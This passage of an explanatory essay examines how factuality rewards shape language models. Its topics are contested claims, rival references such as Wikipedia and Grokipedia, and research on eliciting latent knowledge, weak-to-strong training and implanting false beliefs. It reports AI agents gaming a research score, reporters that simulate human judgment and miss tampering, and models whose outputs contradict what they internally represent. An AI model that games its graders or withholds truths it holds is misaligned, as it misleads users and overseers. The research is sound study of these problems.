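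TDBench's tables also don't show whether a change was an update or a correction, because they record when a fact held but not when someone entered it. If an editor changes a start date from 2008 to 2009, the earlier date disappears. Some databases keep both kinds of date, which would let a developer tell whether an old answer key was wrong from the start or needs a year added to its question.

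## Contested claims and rival references

Some questions, such as which country has the most people, can be settled by adding a date. Competent sources continue to disagree about others, such as whether the death penalty is wrong, and a reference that gives a single answer to one of these favors one side. People use "contested" for at least four different situations, and a truthful answer looks different in each.

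| What is contested | Example | Why sources disagree | What a truthful answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled evidence | How the Covid-19 virus first infected people | Nobody has found decisive evidence | Gives the main explanations and the evidence for each |
| A settled matter that some sources dispute | Whether vaccines cause autism | Some sources reject or ignore strong evidence | States the finding, and mentions the dispute if it matters |
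| Values or definitions | Whether the death penalty is wrong; whether Pluto is a planet | People have different priorities or use a word differently | Describes the positions, or names the definition |
| A question too vague to have one answer | Whether coffee is good for you | Sources are answering different questions | Explains what the answer depends on |

US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about the origin of Covid-19, mostly with low confidence, so an answer key that used one agency's conclusion would contain a guess. Astronomers agree about Pluto's size and orbit but disagree about how to define "planet". The International Astronomical Union redefined the word in 2006, and the statement "Pluto is not a planet under the 2006 definition" is true. Vague questions are the easiest to repair, because a developer can often rewrite them to have one answer.

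Many public arguments mix disputes about definitions, evidence and values. Whether lockdowns worked depends on what counts as a lockdown, on evidence that is stronger for some measures than others, and on how much schooling a person would give up to prevent a death.

People also disagree about which row of the table a claim belongs in. Tobacco companies kept presenting the link between smoking and lung cancer as unsettled long after the evidence was strong. Facebook made the opposite mistake in February 2021, when it began removing posts that called the Covid-19 virus man-made. It dropped the rule in May as officials started to take a laboratory origin more seriously. A grader has the same difficulty, since conflicting passages don't by themselves show whether the evidence is thin or some of the passages are wrong.

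### What a model learns from a 60–40 split

If 60% of sources back a claim and 40% deny it, what a model learns about the claim depends on the reward formula. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results.

The simplest reward picks one source at random and gives the model 1 if its answer agrees with that source and 0 if not. If the model states the claim with probability x and denies it otherwise, its expected reward is

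0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

When references disagree about a claim and a model is rewarded for matching them, it gets the most reward by always stating the majority position as fact, even if the split is only 51–49. Answering "Sources disagree about this" gets no reward because it matches neither side.

Using a stored answer key means choosing a source once and keeping it. On a single question, the model can then learn the position of whichever source the key's writer happened to read. Across many questions, if the model can't predict which side the writer took, its best strategy is still to give the majority position.

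A second design asks the model to state its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1, and penalizes the squared error:

r = 1 − (c − y)²

The reward is 1 − (y − c)², where c is the model's stated confidence in the claim, and y is 1 if the randomly chosen source backs the claim and 0 if it denies it. If the source has a 60% chance of backing the claim, the expected reward is 1 − 0.6(1 − c)² − 0.4c². Its slope, 1.2(1 − c) − 0.8c, is zero at c = 0.6, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating 60% confidence.

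If 60% of the sources back a claim, a model scored against those sources does best by stating 60% confidence, whether the claim is true or false. This looks like honest uncertainty, but the number is the share of sources that agree, not the chance that the claim is true. If six of ten websites copied the same press release, the model would still learn to say 60%. And "I am 60% confident that the death penalty is wrong" is a strange way to report that 60% of the sources oppose it.

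Glenn Brier proposed a squared-error score for weather forecasts in 1950. It works well when forecasts are compared with what actually happened, such as whether it rained. A developer can use it in the same way for claims that later evidence settles, but not for claims where the only available reference is another source's opinion.

The third design is the no-contradiction reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who checked each answer against eight passages. If each passage independently supports the claim with probability 0.6 and otherwise denies it, an answer that simply asserts the claim has a 1.7% chance (0.6⁸) of avoiding contradiction, and one that simply denies it has a 0.07% chance (0.4⁸). An answer that omits the subject always passes. So does one that accurately attributes a view to its source, provided that the grader distinguishes reporting a view from endorsing it.

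| What the model does | Expected reward for matching one random source | Expected squared-error reward | Expected no-contradiction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the claim with certainty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.017 |
| Denies it with certainty | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0007 |
| States 60% confidence | 0 | 0.76 | Depends on the grader |
| Reports who holds which view | 0 | – | 1 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | – | 1 |

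Real passages often don't address the disputed point. If only half of them support or contradict the bare claim, it passes about 17% of the time. It passes even more often if the passages are copied from one another, or if the grader follows the majority instead of failing the answer when a single page contradicts it.

The no-contradiction rule is more troubling for settled matters. If 95% of passages support a true claim and the model's answer is checked against eight of them, a model that states the claim still loses its reward about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), while omitting the claim carries no penalty. A small group that publishes enough pages could therefore discourage a model from stating a well-established fact. Attributing the claim to a source protects the reward but can mislead the reader. For example, "According to NASA, the Earth is round" is accurate but makes the shape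 of the Earth sound like NASA's opinion.

### A political slant from uncontroversial facts

An early experiment suggests that a developer who tries to avoid these problems by training only on undisputed questions may still not get a neutral model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then used them to score political opinions.

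They trained openly documented Pythia language models in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, separately on four sets of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, the science questions of SciQ, the Wikipedia-based claims of FEVER, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of opinions written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning opinion on the same topic and in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning opinions got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

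Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the reward models' left lean. One was that the training sets contained political material, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other sets, and had removed it before training. The other was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To check this, they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It leaned left on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result there. On the other three sets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the reward models, and the researchers left the cause open.

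The left-leaning statements may have been accurate more often, but the results by topic suggest that this doesn't fully explain the gap. Adding the paper's overall gap to its adjustment for each topic gives the left-leaning side an advantage of about 0.23 on labor unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where scientific evidence bears much more directly on the dispute. On the death penalty, the right-leaning side led by about 0.15. A reward that tracked only truth should not lean either way on pure questions of value.

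A likelier explanation, though also a guess, is that a model learns in pretraining that people who write carefully sourced text tend to hold certain political views. Training on facts could then raise the score of anything that sounds like those people. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's opinions more convincingly than the other's, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Repeating the training with the true and false labels shuffled would help show whether the lean comes from learning facts at all.

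How a developer should respond to such a lean depends on its cause. Removing it would make the model less truthful if it comes from accuracy, but if it comes from association, it is a systematic error that has spread from facts to opinions. The experiment can't show which cause applies to any particular statement, and it tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained on their scores. Fulay and colleagues found a similar lean in reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, so factual training is not the only possible source.

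### The dispute over Wikipedia's neutrality

Another approach is to choose a reference that handles contested topics fairly, but people disagree about which one does. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001, is its best-known critic. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that articles should take no side on divisive political and religious topics, "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". He has also called for Wikipedia to host competing articles on the same subject and abolish its blacklist of sources.

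Wikipedia instead weights views by their prominence in reliable sources, so the argument is about whether agreement among academics and journalists is evidence. It usually is when the question is whether a vaccine is safe, because data can prove researchers wrong. Sanger's complaint is much stronger for questions such as whether a tax is fair, where agreement among professors may mostly reflect who becomes a professor. But his rule covers any divisive topic, so if enough people disputed a medical finding, an article could no longer state it plainly.

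In November 2025, Jimmy Wales objected that the article "Gaza genocide" stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, a charge that Israel and many governments reject. He wanted the opening to attribute the charge to those who made it. Other editors replied that the wording followed long discussion and reflected the weight of scholarly and human-rights sources. The question depends on both evidence about conduct and intent and the interpretation of a legal definition. A factuality grader that uses the article as its reference has no part in that discussion, but the editors' wording determines whether a model's unattributed statement of the charge counts as supported.

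US officials have also put pressure on Wikipedia. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, and questioned its tax-exempt status. In August two Republicans on the House oversight committee asked the foundation for records about organized efforts to slant articles, especially on Israel. Asking whether organized groups are manipulating such a widely used reference is reasonable, but many of Wikipedia's editors write under pseudonyms, and some may avoid a subject if they think officials will try to identify them. The articles could then become more slanted, toward whichever views editors feel safer expressing.

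Sanger (2026) writes in *Knowledge in an Age of Black Boxes* that on 18 June 2026 he proposed a group within Wikipedia devoted to intellectual tolerance. Four days later, he says, he learned that Wikipedia had permanently blocked him for promoting the group online. Wikipedia has a long-standing rule against recruiting sympathizers from outside to sway its decisions, so the block need not reflect hostility to his views, though the rule is unlikely to reassure anyone who already suspects such hostility.

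Wikipedia's defenders mostly argue that it is the best shared reference available, not that it is free of bias. In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman calls it "a shared anchor for what's factual in a disputed and partisan world". Another defense is that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation", according to an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* quoted in DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026).

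That is a good argument for readers, who can open an article's discussion page and see who objected to a sentence and why. It is weaker for training because a grader normally retrieves only the article, so the training signal reflects the outcome of the editors' debate but none of the objections.

### Grokipedia as a rival reference

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, all written by its chatbot Grok. Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal and called it "Wokepedia", but he still built on it. Adair (2026), the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

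Grokipedia copies many articles from Wikipedia, which Wikipedia's license permits, and some of the copies acknowledge their origin. Michigan Public (2025) found that Grokipedia's article on buttocks was nearly identical to Wikipedia's, but without the pictures. According to Indicator's *grokipedia cites a nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, over half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, while Grok has substantially rewritten a smaller share, often on sensitive subjects. Because much of the agreement between the two encyclopedias comes from copying, a developer gains little by accepting claims on which they agree. Where they disagree, the developer still has to decide which to believe.

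For *What did Elon change?* (2025), researchers collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, and compared their text and citations with Wikipedia's. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, reports figures from the Cornell Tech study of the site's sources. About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classed as deprecated or generally unreliable. The contrast was sharper on controversial topics:

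| Controversial articles that cite at least one | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally unreliable" source | 85.3% | 53% |
| "Blacklisted" source | Nearly 22% | 2.0% |

Some of this gap may come from length. Grokipedia's articles can be several times as long as Wikipedia's, and an article with more citations is more likely to include an unreliable one. If both sites chose unreliable sources at the same rate per citation, Grokipedia would need about two and a half times as many citations per article to account for the difference in the first row, and about twelve times as many to account for the second. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in blacklisted sources.

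A supporter of Grokipedia could also object to using these lists as the standard, since Wikipedia's editors drew them up and Sanger wants to abolish one of them. That objection has some force for political commentary, but much less for the forum and conspiracy websites mentioned in the title of Indicator's article.

Adair was unusually well placed to check Grokipedia's accuracy because it had written about him. He found 32 errors in a 5,600-word article on his career, roughly one every 175 words. Only seven looked like pure invention. A second article confused him with a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002, and attributed both a minor-league career and a Pulitzer Prize to one person. Wikipedia's article on Adair had 700 words and no errors. This is a tiny sample, since it covers only one man's biography.

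He does credit Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and says it can add context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's article about Adair, for example, contains no criticism of his work. An encyclopedia can leave out one side even when every sentence is accurate, and checking it claim by claim would not detect the omission.

Sanger's *Grokipedia* traces several errors in an early Grokipedia entry to bad sources, though he might have been expected to welcome a rival to Wikipedia. He concludes that Grok did not exercise the judgment needed to second-guess a source when others conflicted with it. Fact-checking graders need the same judgment.

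Other chatbots have begun to rely on Grokipedia. In March 2026, the web traffic analysis company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of the site in AI systems' answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, according to DiResta and Robertson. Wikipedia had about 25 million. A grader that searches the open web could also retrieve Grokipedia's pages, even if its developer never chose the site as a reference.

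Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported in February that Grok was also proposing most of the changes it approved. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes. Before the system stopped, it had accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions.

Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson first noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they suggested adding the plain fact that SpaceX had gone public in June, and found that other people's requests to add it were still waiting too. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. To see whether articles were changing out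 of view, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt, and found no changes to the text. By August more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting for review, and xAI had given no public explanation.

The public log of edits was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, although their content often remained in the articles. For instance, the log now lists nine of ten launch-week changes to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, but the article seems to include them. This makes it hard for an outsider to use the log to find out when a false statement entered the encyclopedia or who asked for it.

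Adair says that Grokipedia's updates resumed in late September but that its articles are still often out of date. From 12 June, when SpaceX went public, until updates resumed, a grader relying on Grokipedia would have found no support for the true and easily confirmed statement that SpaceX was a public company.

### When an official source changes its position

Official sources can reverse their positions, even in a subject such as medicine, where a developer might prefer them to an encyclopedia. For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote its page on the subject to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines,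 said he had ordered the change.

The change to the CDC's page did not follow new evidence of harm. The case for the new wording is that no study can rule out every possible risk, and that researchers have studied some vaccines, particularly the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, far more than others. Both points are correct, but the same standard would forbid almost any claim that something doesn't cause autism, and researchers have looked hard for a link. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues found, in a study of 657,461 Danish children, no more autism among those who had received the MMR vaccine than among those who had not.

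Whether vaccines cause autism belongs in the table's second row, as a settled matter that some sources dispute, though one of those sources is now a national health agency. Adding a date to the question would not help, as it would with an outdated entry, because the correct answer stayed the same when the agency's page changed in November 2025. Yet a grader with a copy of the page from October would accept "vaccines do not cause autism", and one with a copy from December could reject it.

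Even the December copy is ambiguous. The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A grader would find support for the claim if it retrieved the heading, but something close to a contradiction if it retrieved the paragraph below. That paragraph does not assert that vaccines cause autism, but a model reading quickly for agreement or conflict might well treat it as if it did.

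The harm from one changed page depends on how the reward uses sources. The effect is negligible if the grader picks one source at random from a hundred, but the verdict can flip if the grader gives more weight to government websites. DiResta complains that Grokipedia also leaves it unclear whether vaccines cause autism, so a developer who checked the CDC against Grokipedia could find apparent confirmation.

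A model should be able to state that the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, because that is true. But training goes wrong when it treats an agency's position and the state of the evidence as the same fact.

### Rules for disputed facts

Governments and companies have written rules about how models should handle such cases. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies to language models federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A second principle requires neutrality and forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December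 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

Supporters can argue that the wording is reasonable and that a company can comply largely by disclosing its instructions and tests. The order also cites real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Critics answer that the government is taking sides while judging neutrality, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogma". A company with federal contracts might also hesitate to let its model contradict an official position. The order does not require agreement with official positions, but it does not define "reliable information", so one reader could conclude that the reliable evidence on vaccines and autism is clear and another that the CDC's new page makes it contradictory.

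The companies' own rules come closer to distinguishing between the kinds of dispute. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them to describe significant viewpoints fairly without giving undue deference to weakly supported ones. The models should give priority to views supported by reliable sources on questions about the natural world, and to the views of legitimate representatives of the communities concerned on social questions.

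Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for balance mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer. The constitution also accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. A model that does this could contradict an agency that is wrong, but it could also be confidently wrong itself.

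Someone applying either document still has to judge whether the evidence on a question is clear and which sources are reliable, and this is the hardest step. The documents affect factuality training only if developers build them into the grader. Under either company's rules, a good answer about vaccines and autism would state that large studies have found no link, and would mention the CDC's change of position if the user asked about it. Under a strict no-contradiction reward, that answer could score 0 if the CDC's new page were among the eight passages, while a refusal to discuss the subject would score 1.

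## Whether the model learns the truth or learns the reference

Suppose a developer uses the CDC's new page as a reference, and the trained model starts to say that vaccines might cause autism. The model may have learned the page's claim as information about vaccines, or it may still store the finding that large studies showed no link and have learned only that answers resembling the page are rewarded. A user would see the same answer in both cases.

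A truth-reporting model gives the answer it represents as true, which may be a falsehood it has learned. A reference-predicting model gives the answer it predicts the reference contains. Researchers cannot directly observe what a model represents as true, so they infer it from whether the model keeps to an answer when challenged, whether it uses the fact in other tasks, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity on other true statements.

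The two kinds of model give different answers in only one of four situations:

| Situation | Truth-reporting model | Reference-predicting model |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is right and the model knows the fact | True | True |
| The reference is wrong and the model has learned the same error | False | False |
| The reference is wrong, and the model knows the truth but can't foresee the error | True | True |
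| The reference is wrong, and the model knows the truth and can foresee the error | True | False |

A model that learns to predict a mostly accurate reference still gives the true answer when it can't predict an error in it, because the truth is the best guess at what the reference says. It can predict an error only if the question appeared in training or the error follows a pattern. On new questions with scattered errors, its answers are therefore indistinguishable from those of a model that learned the truth.

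Ordinary test scores don't show whether a model has learned the truth or the reference. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a truthful model that has learned every fact scores 97%. A model that has learned the same facts but predicts the answer key would score between 97% and 100%, depending on how many of the errors it predicts. A developer who saw a score of 99% would probably credit the extra two points to better knowledge.

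### A test that could tell them apart

The informative questions are those where the developer knows that the reference is wrong and the model had good evidence of the truth before training. Such questions are scarce. Of 10,000 questions with a 3% error rate, 300 have wrong keys, and if the model knew the truth on half of them, 150 remain. That is enough to measure how often the model gives the false answer to within about eight percentage points, but someone first has to find the 300 errors. Planting errors is easier:

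1. Choose questions that the model usually but not always answers correctly.
2. Replace some of the keys with false answers. Let some of the errors be unrelated and others follow a rule, such as dating every battle in one war a year late.
3. Train one copy of the model on the altered keys and another on the correct ones.
4. Ask both copies the training questions and some new questions that the rule would cover, and count how often each gives the particular false answer.

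One test is to train two copies of a model on the same questions about battles in a war, one with correct answer keys and the other with keys that date each battle a year late. The first copy's false answers provide a baseline for how many would have appeared anyway. The second copy has memorized exceptions if it gives false answers only to the training questions, but it has learned a general rule if it also dates other battles in the war a year late.

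Neither result shows whether the model still represents the true dates as correct. To find out, a researcher could ask the model how old a general was at the battle, ask it separately which date the encyclopedia gives and when the battle actually took place, or examine its internal activity.

### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave a general argument that training on human judgments may produce a model that predicts those judgments. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to put a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor has to represent this to forecast the image correctly.

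The developers want to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on the answers of people who watched the video. A reporter could do well in this training as a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own representation of events into an answer. It could also do well as a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The argument can be set out in premises:

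1. The training labels record what people conclude from the video.
2. A human simulator reproduces those conclusions, so it matches every label, right or wrong.
3. A direct translator matches the labels only where people are right.
4. Training favors the reporter that matches more labels.
5. So any labelling error favors the simulator, and without errors the two are tied.

The labels therefore never favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside and look for something else that might favor the translator when the labels favor neither side. In factuality training, the reference replaces the human labellers and contains errors, so the less favorable form of the argument applies.

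A penalty on complexity might favor the translator over the simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Christiano and colleagues reply that the mapping can grow without limit as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They give a similar reply to a penalty on computing time, but are less sure of that reply.

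They also consider comparing a reporter's answers across cases. A simulator might report tampering where it is obvious and deny it in a nearly identical case where people would miss it. Similar checks work for factual questions. For example, a model that reproduced Wikipedia would say that Lúcio Costa was born in 1902 and was 29 in 1936, which can't both be true. But a reporter could also learn to pass the consistency checks that people can apply. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rejects a different proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator could vary its answers by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

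All these replies use a worst-case standard, under which one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a training method. The argument therefore shows that training can produce a simulator, not that it usually does. Premise 4 also describes an ideal optimizer, but actual training stops after a limited number of steps, and GRPO can reward a false answer only if the model produces it.

Factual questions differ from the diamond case in ways that make both the truth and the reference easier to learn. A language model learned its facts from human writing, so it already stores them in human terms and needs little translation to report them. But pretraining also taught it to predict Wikipedia's sentences, including the false ones, so it already has much of what it needs to simulate the reference.

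### What makes a reference easy to predict

A model with billions of weights needs very little of its capacity to memorize scattered errors in the reference. If 300 of 10,000 reference answers are wrong, recording which ones takes about 1,900 bits, and recording which of 16 plausible candidates each wrong answer is takes another 1,200. The total is roughly 400 bytes.

Exceptions are harder to learn than to store, because the model has to learn each one separately from the reward, as it did with the arbitrary falsehoods in Yue and Vance's experiments. Scattered errors in the reference therefore tend to produce a model that reports the truth except for some errors it has memorized.

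Predictable errors differ from random ones because one short rule can cover hundreds of answer keys. Krestnikov's models favored the truth over random errors but not over a single false rule, which suggests that truth has no built-in advantage when errors are predictable.

A model could also learn to predict the reference only on quiz-style questions and report the truth everywhere else. Question sets have a recognizable style. SimpleQA's questions, for example, are short and each has one unchanging answer, while people who chat with a model ask longer and vaguer ones. If a model learned this, a quiz-style test would overstate how often users get the reference's errors, and a test made of ordinary conversations would not detect that the model had learned to predict the reference.

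### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a model copies its teacher's mistakes. Working at OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels and then used its predictions, including the wrong ones, to train a much larger model from the GPT-4 family. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

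PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, then PGR is 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, and about a quarter with the weakest teacher. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Students still beat their teachers in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to match the teacher's labels.

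The students copied some of their teachers' errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of the questions, a student that always gave the true answer would agree with it on exactly 70% of them. The real students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and copying increased during training. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

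The kind of error mattered as much as the number. Burns and colleagues tried several sets of labels with the same error rate. Student models quickly learned the errors when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but their accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random.

In the most extreme version, every question included the teacher's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The recovered gap fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, so the students did almost exactly as well as their teacher. A factuality reward would create a similar situation if the model could see the passages the grader later used.

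Besides examining the students' answers, the researchers trained probes on correct labels to measure what the students represent internally. Averaged over some of the tasks, a probe on the original model was 72% accurate. After the model had trained on the weak teacher's labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal representations, even though the model's own answers repeated some of the labels' errors.

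Models would probably copy mistakes more often in factuality training than they did in this experiment. The researchers point out that pretraining had not explicitly taught their strong models to imitate weak ones, which may have made the weak models' mistakes harder to copy. By contrast, almost any language model has already been trained on Wikipedia's mistakes. The tasks also mostly tested skills, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, where many correct labels can help a model answer a question whose own label is wrong. Correct labels help much less with isolated facts.

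### Later work on weak teachers

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations for why student models outperform their teachers: the student has more capacity, its training includes stronger constraints, or training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long. If early stopping explains much of the effect, longer factuality training would make a model more like its reference.

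*Trust Functions* (2026) used the teacher model's internal states to predict which of its labels were right, and trained the student model only on the labels predicted to be right. On multiple-choice questions about the world, maths problems and chess puzzles, these students did almost as well as students trained on true answers. This method can't work directly when the reference is an encyclopedia, because an encyclopedia has no internal states.

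Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a larger improvement. Two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to train one with 4 billion. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work. But Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Measuring PGR also requires true answers, which a developer with only a flawed reference doesn't have.

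### Truths a model does not state

A model can output one answer while its internal activity indicates another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced this mismatch in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight openly available models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when a question contained the name Alice and followed a false rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's labels marked a sum correct only if its first digit was one too high, and placed a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it was east of Greenwich.

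The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's labels scored 0.53 on the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closes about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. When only the name changed and not the difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

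When Bob's name appeared, the models gave the answer the false rule required, but their middle layers still encoded the true answer. The later layers sometimes encoded the model's output instead, so a probe there could be misleading. A separate detector that looked for unusual patterns across all layers distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Factuality training is less likely to preserve the truth in this way. The models had to retain the truth because they were still rewarded for answering Alice's questions correctly, whereas a wrong answer key usually isn't paired with other examples that reward the correct answers. The evidence on stored facts is also mixed. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres, but regional capitals and book authors gave no usable result because the models hardly learned Bob's errors on them.

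Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output probabilities. For example, a model may call almost every statement true but give "true" a higher probability when the statement is true. Raising the probability required for a "true" verdict would correct its verdicts without probing its internal activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that this kind of offset explains most of the probes' advantage in its tests. The knowledge that no such correction could recover added only 0.008 to 0.076 to the AUROC. An offset can't explain the result of Mallen and colleagues, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, but it is a good reason to check a model's output probabilities before claiming that it has hidden knowledge.

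A probe may also detect features of the question instead of the model's knowledge. If questions about famous people are usually easy, a probe can predict that the model will answer correctly just by detecting fame. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates the two by comparing information that any model could get from the question with information that only the answering model has. Christiano and colleagues worry that researchers might mistake a part of the network that represents what humans think for one that represents the truth. The same mistake could happen with a probe trained on labels from Wikipedia.

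A probe can find the right answer inside a model even when training didn't teach the model to withhold it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied cases where a model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates, without any training on wrong answers. A probe on the final layer still found the right candidate 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. To show that the reward caused a gap between what the probe finds and what the model outputs, a developer therefore needs a comparison with the model before factuality training.

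Researchers can also try to elicit information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the ordinary one leaves out. When the answer key is wrong, the easiest first step is to rephrase the question, because the model may have learned the false answer for only one wording.

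### How deeply a model holds an implanted falsehood

Training can also change what a model takes to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from recent events that could easily have happened, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

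- a system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20 written by Claude;
- AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another;
- training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the falsehood was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They first checked whether the model used the falsehood when not asked about it directly. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that were prompted or trained on documents mostly acted on the falsehood in these tasks, but edited models did not.

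The differences between the methods were clearer when the models were challenged. The researchers told each model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had Claude argue against the falsehood over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the falsehood, while models trained on documents usually defended it unless it was blatantly absurd. Having a trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer made almost no difference.

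A standard truth probe of the models' internal states classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, even though they abandoned the same falsehoods when challenged. Passing such a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues add that the probe may pick up a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods.

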